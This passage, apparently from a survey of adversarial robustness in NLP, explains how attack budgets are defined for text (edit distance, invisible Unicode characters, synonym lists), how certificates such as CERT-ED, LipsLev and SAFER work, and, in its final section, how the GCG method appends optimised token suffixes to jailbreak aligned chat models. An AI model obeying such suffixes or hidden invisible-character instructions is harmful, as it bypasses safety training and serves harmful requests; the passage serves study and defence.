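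Researchers therefore count changes instead of measuring their size. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. To compute it, compare the first characters of texts S and T. If they match, drop both and move on. If they differ, then

d(S, T) = 1 + min{ d(rest of S, T), d(S, rest of T), d(rest of S, rest of T) }

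Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If one text is empty, the distance is the number of characters in the other. The distance between "hate" and "ate" is one. The distance between "form" and "from" is two, because swapping adjacent characters doesn't count as a single edit.

### The same limit on a short and a long text

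Common budgets are a number of character edits, a number of changed words, or a percentage of the words. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) mostly allows one or two character edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of whole words. The effect of each budget depends heavily on the length of the text. The table assumes six characters per word, including the space.

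| Budget | Ten-word message | 300-word article |
|---|---|---|
| 5 character edits | 8% of the characters, enough to misspell half the words | 0.3% of the characters |
| 2 changed words | 20% of the words | 0.7% of the words |
| 10% of the words | 1 word | 30 words |

A fixed limit on the number of edits lets an attacker change a larger share of a short text than of a long one. A percentage limit avoids this, but 5% of a 600-word article is still 30 words, enough to rewrite the two sentences that give its conclusion. In a ten-word message, 5% is half a word, so the attacker can change either one word or none, depending on how the software rounds.

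Character and word budgets don't convert into each other at a fixed rate. Replacing "children" with "kids" is one word edit but six character edits. Deleting a space is a single character edit, but it merges two words into one, which counts as two word edits (a substitution and a deletion).

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible single-character edit on items from AG-News, a collection of short news texts sorted by topic. The items that kept their correct label under every edit averaged 248 characters, and the rest averaged 221. The researchers suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text.

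### One edit can matter more than fifteen

Changing "now" to "not" in the sentence "The drug is now safe" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. Writing the whole sentence in capitals takes 15 edits and doesn't change the meaning. Any budget that allows an edit therefore allows the reversal, but the capitals need a budget of at least 15. If a system first converts everything to lower case, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues do, capitals don't count as edits, but replacing "twenty" with "20" still takes six.

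Whether the reversal changes the correct answer depends on the task. A topic classifier should label both sentences as medicine, while a classifier that detects safety warnings should treat them differently. Huang, Marchant and colleagues make a similar point about their own threat model, noting that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective, whereas fake-news detection typically relies on features spread across the text. A limit of two or three edits is therefore a reasonable proxy for an unchanged correct answer in some tasks and a bad one in others.

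A low edit count is a better sign that text is still readable than that a person would not notice the changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that popular attacks limit edit distance to keep their changes imperceptible, but a reader can usually see a single typo. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) says that jumbling the inner letters of words could be imperceptible, citing reading studies in which it may not have affected readers. But readers can understand a scrambled word and still notice that it is scrambled.

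### A set small enough to search

An edit count works better for the image budget's other uses, which are comparing results, training models and proving robustness. It also has an advantage over the 8/255 image budget, because a computer can test every allowed combination of edits when the budget is small.

Suppose a text has 100 characters drawn from 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. An attacker with one edit has:

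- 100 × 26 = 2,600 substitutions
- 100 deletions
- 101 × 27 = 2,727 insertions, since there are 101 places to insert a symbol

One edit gives at most 5,427 altered texts. The true number is a little lower because some edits give the same result. For instance, inserting a copy of a letter before the original gives the same text as inserting it after. Two edits give roughly 5,427² / 2, or 15 million, altered texts.

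Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used exhaustive search to check how much an ordinary attack misses. They took sentences from film reviews and allowed up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. A sentence had up to 206 variants with one typo, 21,116 with two and 1,436,026 with three.

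| Training method | Unaltered sentences | Under attack | All variants tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

When the researchers tested every variant, adversarial training proved less effective than it had first appeared. The model had learned to resist the attack used in training, but that attack missed many of the typos that could fool it. Exhaustive search is probably worth running when reporting robustness to one or two edits on short texts, because it gives the exact robustness instead of an upper bound.

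Edit budgets can be compared only if they are reported with the unit, the permitted operations and the set of symbols as well as the number of edits. On AG-News, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed only keyboard typos, so a budget of one character edit gave at most 722 variants of a text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any insertion, deletion or substitution, and the same budget gave up to 85,686 variants, over a hundred times as many.

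An edit count is a good basis for comparing, training and certifying models. But it is an unreliable way to judge whether the edits have changed the correct answer, and it is almost useless for judging whether a person would notice them.

### Certificates that count edits

Exhaustive search soon becomes too slow as the budget or the text grows, so longer texts need a proof. For images, an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel vary independently within its own interval, and the usual proof tracks those intervals through the network. This method doesn't carry over directly to text, because a text budget limits *how many* positions change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues point out that intervals wide enough to cover a substitution at any one position would also cover texts in which every symbol had changed. Insertions and deletions add another difficulty because they change the length of the input.

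CERT-ED gets around this with randomized smoothing, the method that Olivier and Raj applied to Whisper, but it deletes words at random instead of adding random noise. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word from each copy with probability p, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and takes the most common label.

Suppose an attacker has replaced r words. With probability p^r the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could just as well have come from the original text. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. In the worst case, the leading label loses that share and the runner-up gains it. The label is safe if

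leader's share − runner-up's share > 2(1 − p^r).

Solving for r gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the proof covers:

r = ⌊ log_p( 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2 ) ⌋

Here μ₁ is a lower bound on the leader's share, μ₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and the brackets mean rounding down. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same formula covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Earlier certificates often covered only substitutions, so inserting a single word made them void.

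With a deletion rate of 90%, a radius of 2 requires a lead of 38 percentage points, such as 69% to 31%, and a radius of 6 requires a lead of 94 points. Even a unanimous vote can't give a radius of 7. A higher deletion rate raises this maximum but leaves the classifier less text to use.

| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Median radius | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Same, without smoothing |
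|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topic) | 38 | 80% | 2 | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 2 | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 6 | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 8 | 92.1% | 94.2% |

The classifier receives on average about eight words of an AG-News item and still gets the topic right 93% of the time. Film reviews and emails have nearly the same length and deletion rate, but the median email reaches the ceiling of 6, while the median review reaches only 2. This fits the remark about single adjectives, because when a few words determine the answer, deleting most of the text often removes them and makes the vote closer.

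LipsLev, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, works on characters and uses no random sampling. A classifier gives each label a score, and the margin over a rival label is the correct label's score minus the rival's. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, k edits can change it by at most kG. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, so a margin of 2.7 with G = 1 gives a radius of 2. If there are several rival labels, the certified radius is the smallest result among them.

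The hard part is finding G. The researchers bound how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference between two sequences, even sequences of different lengths, and multiply the bounds together. During training, they also divide each layer's output by its bound, which keeps G at or below 1.

On AG-News, the version of LipsLev with the highest accuracy on unaltered text gave these results:

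| Measure | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the strongest attack tried | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Accuracy with every variant tried | 62.07% | too slow to compute |
| Accuracy that LipsLev could certify | 38.80% | 13.93% |

The model was right on 74.80% of unaltered texts. At distance 1, the exhaustive search shows that its true robust accuracy is 62.07%, about 23 points higher than LipsLev can prove. At distance 2, the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%. LipsLev is much faster, however, taking about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive search at distance 1.

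The limit lowers accuracy sharply. On film-review sentences, similar networks trained without the limit scored 87%, but LipsLev could certify none of their answers. With the limit, accuracy fell to 67%, and LipsLev certified 7% at distance 1. Always giving the same answer would score about 56%. LipsLev did much better on long texts. On a set of fake-news articles, one version certified 75% at distance 2, though the researchers tested only 50.

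All of these networks have a single convolutional layer, which processes a few neighbouring characters at a time. LipsLev doesn't yet cover transformers, the design behind current language models. Their sensitivity has no general upper bound, and most of them first group characters into tokens, so a proof would also have to bound how much one typo can change the grouping. CERT-ED works with any network design because it needs only the classifier's answers, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran it on the transformer RoBERTa.

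### What a radius of 2 promises

The recipient of a text usually doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it. Edit distance is the same in both directions, so a certificate computed on the received text also covers the unknown original. If the certified radius is 2 and the attacker made at most two edits, the system would have given the original the same label.

For LipsLev, two edits are two characters, which is too few to change "good" to "bad". For CERT-ED, they are two whole words, which the attacker may replace with anything. But a character edit that adds or removes a space can count as two word edits, so a word radius of 2 covers any one typo and covers two typos only if neither touches a space. CERT-ED's guarantee is also statistical, because it estimates the vote from 4,000 random copies. The published radii hold with 95% confidence.

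Neither certificate guarantees that the label is correct. If two edits reverse a text's meaning, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will not change its label, which is the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The guarantee also covers only edits within the radius. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues tried an attack that could replace more words, it cut accuracy on film reviews from 94.8% to 8.0% for an ordinary model and from 87.9% to 54.0% for CERT-ED. Most of this large improvement from smoothing was not certified.

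### Changes that readers cannot see

Some edits to text are invisible. Computers store text as numbered characters under a standard called Unicode, and different sequences of numbers can look identical on screen. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues study four types of change: characters with no visible shape, look-alike letters from other alphabets, control characters that alter the display order, and control characters that delete their neighbours.

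The attacker had a budget of zero to five injections. With five, the attacker could get a chosen answer up to 80% of the time from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model that picks out names in text gave a chosen label in up to 90.2% of cases. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, perhaps because the models' software already discarded them.

The character count means very little when edits are imperceptible. One injection counts as one character if it is a look-alike letter but ten if it is a reordering, so five reorderings produce a much larger edit distance than five look-alikes. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues also observe that an attacker can raise the budget indefinitely without any visible effect, and the title of their paper contains 1,000 invisible characters.

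Limiting the percentage of characters changed works no better. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an attack that swapped look-alike letters into AI-generated texts to fool a detector. Detection fell from 100% to 87% when 5% of the characters changed, about 15 per text, and to 59% at 20%. Raising the limit to 30% made no further difference. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), characters that looked similar but not identical to the originals sharply reduced the performance of several models but affected human readers mildly or not at all.

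Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a general defence that renders the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR). On a translation model, this stopped every attack except some that used look-alike characters, but it lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

Two years later, some of the same researchers broke the OCR defence by adding up to five small accent marks to each text (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023, *When Vision Fails*). The accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier protected by OCR fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to push it below 50%. The marks are visible, so the researchers tested whether people could still understand the text. They asked 194 people to judge 12 short sentences, and at least 80% answered correctly on each one. Their remedy is to strip the accent marks before the text reaches the model,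 which works only where the accents don't carry meaning relevant to the model's task.

Stripping and replacing characters in this way is called normalisation. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a detector of AI-generated English text, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing. A version trained on normalised text but tested on raw text caught 11% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible spaces. Training on raw text, which included attacked examples, raised these rates to 86% and 74%. When the researchers also normalised each text before running the detector, both rates rose to 96.98%, the same as for unattacked text. Normalisation made little difference to the other ten types of attack in the benchmark, including paraphrasing.

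This suggests that a budget should count only the edits that remain after normalisation. Invisible changes that normalisation removes then use none of the attacker's budget and have no effect. However, the filter has to suit the users. Mady and colleagues removed every character in Unicode's "format" category and tested only English. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which shows that invisible characters can also carry hidden instructions to current language models, recommends filtering them out too, but advises against removing whole categories because of emoji. A broad filter may suit a detector of English essays better than a chat service.

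## Limiting text changes to synonyms

Besides a cap on the number of edits, the other common budget for text is a list of permitted replacements for each word, all meant to preserve its meaning. The attacker may change as many words as the list covers. A proper list lets "film" become "movie" but doesn't let "good" become "bad".

Write S(xᵢ) for the words allowed in position i, including the original word xᵢ. The budget is the set of all texts x′ with

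x′ᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every position i.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) compares limiting changes to synonyms with the ℓ∞ limit on images, because every word may change, but each only slightly.

The number of permitted texts grows very quickly with length. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five allowed replacements, there are six options per word, counting the original, and 6^20 possible texts, or about 3.7 × 10^15. A computer testing a million a second would need more than a century to test them all. For the IMDB dataset of film reviews, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10^31 permitted variants per review and a maximum of 10^271.

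### How software builds the list

Attack software usually collects candidate replacements for each word and then filters them. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, to check four ways of collecting candidates.

Some synonyms with the wrong sense come from WordNet itself. It lists two senses of "recommend", one shared with "commend" and the other with "urge" and "advocate". In a film review that ends "I highly recommend it", only "commend" fits. The PWWS attack pools the synonyms of every sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its swaps in news texts and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense.

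Another source of synonyms is word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so antonyms such as "good" and "bad" get similar embeddings too. Attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, and take each word's nearest neighbours as possible replacements.

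The remaining two methods use a masked language model, which predicts a word from the text around it. The attack either hides the original word or leaves it visible, then takes the model's top predictions. But a word can fit a sentence perfectly and still change what it means. Chiang and Lee sorted the top 30 candidates from each method and report these averages:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Another form of the word | Antonym | None of these |
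|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| Masked model, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| Masked model, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

This audit had no human raters. WordNet probably omits some replacements that a reader would accept, and the software that identified the sense of each original word may have made mistakes. The lists may therefore be somewhat better than the audit found, but they would have to be much better to be accurately called lists of synonyms.

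The filters are supposed to catch the rest. The most common one sets a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This is a distance limit in disguise. As Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two embeddings u and v of length 1 satisfy

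‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(u, v)),

so a minimum similarity of 0.5 is a maximum distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 is a maximum distance of 0.45.

Chiang and Lee found that this filter separates true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but is poor at removing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. It also scores other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", higher than real synonyms, so raising the threshold tends to keep swaps that break the grammar.

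A second filter compares embeddings of the whole passage before and after the change. Most of the words stay the same, so the score stays high whatever the new words mean. Antonyms scored about as well as synonyms, and replacing up to ten words with random common ones still left a similarity of roughly 0.80 or more. Attacks often set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower.

Some attacks also use a grammar checker to screen their changes. Chiang and Lee started with 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, a popular checker, found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence.

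Jia and colleagues used a stricter list of substitutes than most. They allowed at most eight neighbours per word, within a maximum distance, and used a language model to reject swaps that made the surrounding text much less probable. They also fixed the list from the original sentence, so an attacker can't drift away from the meaning by replacing a word and then replacing its replacement. When they traced such replacements by linking every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

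### Certifying every combination at once

Interval proofs work better with a synonym list than with a limit on the number of edits, because the list lets each word vary independently within its own small set.

To see how the proof works, suppose that a classifier represents each word by two numbers (real ones use hundreds), and that the list allows these three words in one position:

- "film": (0.2, 0.9)
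- "movie": (0.3, 0.7)
- "picture": (0.1, 0.8)

Jia and colleagues' method draws the smallest box around the permitted words. Here the first number lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0.7 and 0.9. If the next layer computes twice the first number minus the second, its result must lie between 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 and 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. The three words give −0.5, −0.1 and −0.6. The interval contains all three but extends slightly too low, because the box has a corner at (0.1, 0.9), where no word lies.

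The method passes such intervals through every layer to the output. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted swaps can change the prediction. The intervals widen as they pass through the layers, so a failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists. To keep them narrow, Jia and colleagues trained the classifier to minimise the worst-case error the intervals allow, which made each pass through the training data two to four times slower.

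They tested the method on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack was a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them.

| Texts and training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, with intervals | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
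| SNLI, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, with intervals | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

True robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns, so it is known to within one percentage point for the interval-trained IMDB model. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Training on randomly altered copies of the reviews gave much lower accuracy, at 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified.

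*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, as CERT-ED does. It replaces each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, whereas CERT-ED deletes words at random.

When an attacker swaps a word for a permitted synonym, the system draws from the synonym's neighbourhood and not from the original word's. If the two neighbourhoods overlap heavily, most draws could have come from either. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its neighbourhood that word i has in common with any of its permitted synonyms. If the attacker may change all L words, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

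Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L,

so, as with CERT-ED, the answer is safe if the leading label is ahead by more than twice that amount.

With 20 words and 99% overlap at each, the leading label must be 36 percentage points ahead. At 95% overlap, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A long review therefore needs complete overlap at nearly every word. Ye and colleagues achieve this by building each neighbourhood from synonyms of synonyms, so that all the words in a small group share the same neighbourhood.

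Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. For a convolutional network on IMDB, it was 65.58% with neighbourhoods of at most 20 words, 81.16% with at most 100, and 65.13% with at most 1,000. At 1,000, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% to 68%, probably because many of the random replacements no longer meant the same thing as the original words.

Like CERT-ED, SAFER works with any classifier and gives a statistical guarantee. Its certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.35% with BERT, a language model often adapted for classification. On Amazon reviews, however, the convolutional version reached only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' interval method.

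Ye and colleagues ran the interval method on their own synonym list, which includes words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It certified 79.74% on IMDB, which isn't directly comparable to the 74.2% certified with a different list.

### A certificate is only as good as its list

Both methods prove that substitutions from the list won't change the label, but not that the list contains only synonyms. Jia and colleagues print some of the texts that their genetic attack found. In one negative review, the attack changed "worst" to "toughest" and "bad" to "wicked", so the film now belonged on a "truly really wicked Christmas movie list". Certification still requires the label "negative" for this text, though a reader could fairly disagree with that label. In a positive review, the attack changed "incredible how the did it" (the typo is in the original review) to "unthinkable how the am it",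 which is still positive but barely makes sense.

A synonym list can also be too short. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours, so the attacker can't change them. A classifier could get a high certified score by relying on these words. The researchers noticed this risk for words outside the vocabulary, which also have no neighbours, and deleted those words before the model read the text. The certificates also don't cover insertions, deletions or rephrasing.

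A certificate that counts edits or uses a minimum-similarity rule, like that of Ye and colleagues, also covers the unknown original of a received text. The similarity rule allows this because if "film" may replace "movie", then "movie" may replace "film". Nearest-neighbour lists don't guarantee this symmetry, since one word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

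Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, tested models on sentences similar to the certified ones. They altered short film-review sentences to make new, natural-sounding ones, which did not have to keep the original meaning, and looked for a single swap from the synonym list that changed the model's answer to the new sentence. Even for models trained to be provably robust, they found such a sentence for about 96% of the test examples, after changing 1.3 words on average. In one case, replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" in "a bad high school production of musicals" changed the model's answer from negative to positive, although "unhealthy" is a rather poor synonym for "bad" here. The certificates remain valid because each covers one particular sentence, but high certified accuracy on a test set is weaker evidence about other sentences than it appears.

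### What people made of the altered texts

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard synonym attack. The paper reported that TextFooler's changes preserved a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Later studies examined these claims more closely.

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an earlier genetic attack. For each combination of attack and dataset, online workers rated 100 successful attacks, with ten ratings per attack. The workers saw the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, where 4 means "agree".

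People's answers depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

Morris and colleagues also found that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. They counted these errors with LanguageTool, an automated grammar checker that misses many wrong verb forms, so the figure is probably too low.

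Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had people judge 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, with each swap shown in a few words of context. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above "somewhat agree" on whether the meaning survived, compared with 13% for PWWS. The two attacks that use masked language models scored lower, with 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

An attack usually swaps several words. If 24% of swaps are acceptable and swaps are independent, two swaps are both acceptable 6% of the time, and three are all acceptable 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of swaps in real attacks, Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. Swaps aren't really independent, but they argue that this makes their estimate of the failure rate too low.

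Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran the largest survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They showed 378 people over 3,000 reviews in total, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, each at most 50 words long. In the main part, each person saw five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, never two versions of the same text. Participants said whether each review was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

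| Texts | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Morris and colleagues got similar figures when they asked online workers the same question about single sentences from film reviews. The workers judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered.

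An attack can escape notice without preserving the label. BAE was among the least suspicious attacks, but people gave its texts the original label barely more often than they would have by guessing. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which BAE changes "a bad high school production" to "a great high school production". The new sentence is fluent, but the classifier's new answer is correct, so the attack has not caused an error.

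With TextFooler, by contrast, readers usually notice the changes but still label 85.9% of the texts correctly, a rate not statistically distinguishable in the survey from that for unaltered texts. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning, but they required every swap to preserve meaning. A bad review can still be obviously bad after several clumsy substitutions, so for sentiment classification their estimate exaggerates how often the correct answer changes. It would be a better guide for a task in which every detail matters.

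FGA, the least suspicious of the nine attacks, comes from Jia and colleagues' paper. This is mildly reassuring about their list, but the survey's version of FGA could change at most 20% of the words, while their certificate covers changes to all of them.

The survey sampled small and large changes equally, up to 40% of the words, so its averages don't describe what each attack typically produces. Changing more words made texts look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the right label. Capping the number of swaps may therefore help keep changes inconspicuous but do little to ensure that people still label the text correctly.

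Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people more often saw grammar errors in texts they took to be human-written, but this surprising finding is hard to trust. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the result is backwards. This would also explain why BERT-Attack has the lowest rate of errors when people see its texts alone (23.7%) but the highest rate of *added* errors when they see the originals too (55.4%).

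### How much of the vulnerability came from loose limits

Morris and colleagues asked people which word swaps preserved meaning and used their answers to set TextFooler's thresholds. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and added a grammar check with LanguageTool. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, with drops of 71 to 88 percentage points. Raters agreed, on average, that the attack's new swaps preserved meaning.

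The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it raised success again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker had little effect. The 0.98 threshold can't be compared directly with TextFooler's original sentence threshold, because Morris and colleagues also switched to a different sentence encoder. A similarity threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which model computes the similarity.

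Hauser and colleagues found a similar effect with a much milder change. They gave three other attacks the word threshold that TextFooler already had, 0.5, and ran them against BERT on AG-News:

| Attack | Original filters | Success, original filters | Success, word similarity of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| BERT-Attack | Sentence similarity of at least 0.2; at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 20.7% |
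| BAE | Sentence similarity of at least 0.936 | 14.3% | 0.3% |

Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the older genetic attack, but it used a looser word threshold (0.5 rather than 0.75). When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model.

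So a good part of the reported vulnerability came from the budget, but not all of it. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds as strict as 0.9 and 0.98 exclude many swaps that people accept, so attack success under them understates the problem. Jia and colleagues' ordinary IMDB model kept only 7.9% accuracy when swaps were limited to a fairly tight list, though it was a small convolutional network, not BERT. Some attacks within strict limits also succeed with trivial edits. In one, changing "skip the film" to "skip the films" switched BERT's classification of a review from negative to positive.

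### Attackers who do not need good English

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that text research ignores what real attackers want, much as Gilmer and colleagues argued about image research. Chen and colleagues call imperceptibility an unnecessary restriction and note that sentiment analysis, a popular test, has little to do with security. Their own attack uses simple rules, which they consider closer to what real attackers do.

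This is a good objection to counting grammatical errors or readers' suspicion against an attack. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter wants the target to understand it and doesn't care whether it looks edited. Morris and colleagues concede the same about pirated documents, whose readers know about the changes and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider different attackers, such as someone sending a phishing email, where awkward wording may alert the recipient.

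Even if we accept the objection, swaps that destroy the meaning still don't count as successful attacks. If a message no longer reads as abuse, the filter is right to let it through. The attacker needs the message to keep its meaning, so limits on meaning remain relevant even where limits on fluency do not. But the attacker has no reason to stick to a synonym list and can also misspell words or insert new ones, so a certificate over synonyms covers one of the less likely attacks.

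### Asking a language model instead

Large language models offer a way to replace the embeddings and filters. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the models to write the altered texts, arguing that many mainstream word-level attacks produce poor ones. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used them to judge whether altered texts were valid.

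More recent work mostly uses a language model to write the altered text. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a method that instructs a model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, checks whether the result is misclassified, and tries again up to twenty times. Only the instruction limits how much the meaning can change, so nobody can list the permitted texts or certify a classifier against them. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which also generates its text with a language model, says that its altered sentences keep their meaning and criticises BERT-Attack for changing a person's name into a meaningless string.

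*HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that process images and text together, still uses the older method of taking replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings above a similarity threshold. For words without such an embedding, it uses BERT-Attack's masked language model, the source with the fewest true synonyms in Chiang and Lee's audit.

A language model that judges meaning can consider the whole sentence, which should help it catch wrong senses and antonyms. But like the sentence encoders, it is an automatic proxy, and an attack that searches for texts it accepts will tend to find its mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposed testing similarity filters by attacking them directly, and the same test would suit a language-model judge. So would Morris and colleagues' calibration, in which people compare both versions of a sample of accepted texts and rate whether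 the changes preserve the meaning.

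## Limiting the number of tokens in an adversarial suffix

A synonym list suits an attacker who has to alter existing words, but someone who wants a chatbot to fulfil a harmful request can leave the request unchanged and add text after it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated version of this attack, which later researchers adopted as a standard test. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, and automatic searches had had little success.

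The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) method appends an adversarial suffix to a prompt. The suffix is a string of tokens meant to make the model comply. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, often a word or part of one. GCG searches for token replacements in the suffix that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting suffix usually reads as gibberish.

Zou and colleagues gave GCG and three older search methods 20 tokens and 500 steps each. GCG made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests and made Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt 56. They optimised a single suffix on 25 requests to Llama 2, and it worked on 84 of 100 new ones. Suffixes developed on small open models also worked on some commercial models of the time. One raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 to 34.5%, from 8.0% for the request alone.

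### Twenty tokens of anything

For a request P and a maximum length L, the budget is the set of all texts

P + s, where s has at most L tokens.

The request P is the reference input, and every word of it stays in place. Each added token may be anything in the model's vocabulary.

The usual L of 20 is a search setting, not a judgement about how much change is acceptable. Zou and colleagues list it next to the number of steps. People who use the 8/255 budget for images at least argue that it preserves the true label or the look of the picture. A 20-token suffix can be longer than the request it follows, and people easily notice it, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

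The limit also doesn't guarantee that the correct response stays the same. It usually does, because the harmful request is still there, but a few added words can withdraw that request. For example, a suffix of far fewer than 20 tokens can tell the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the correct response is then a joke rather than a refusal. Zou and colleagues had to design around this, because the model would cheerfully agree to such a suffix without producing anything harmful.

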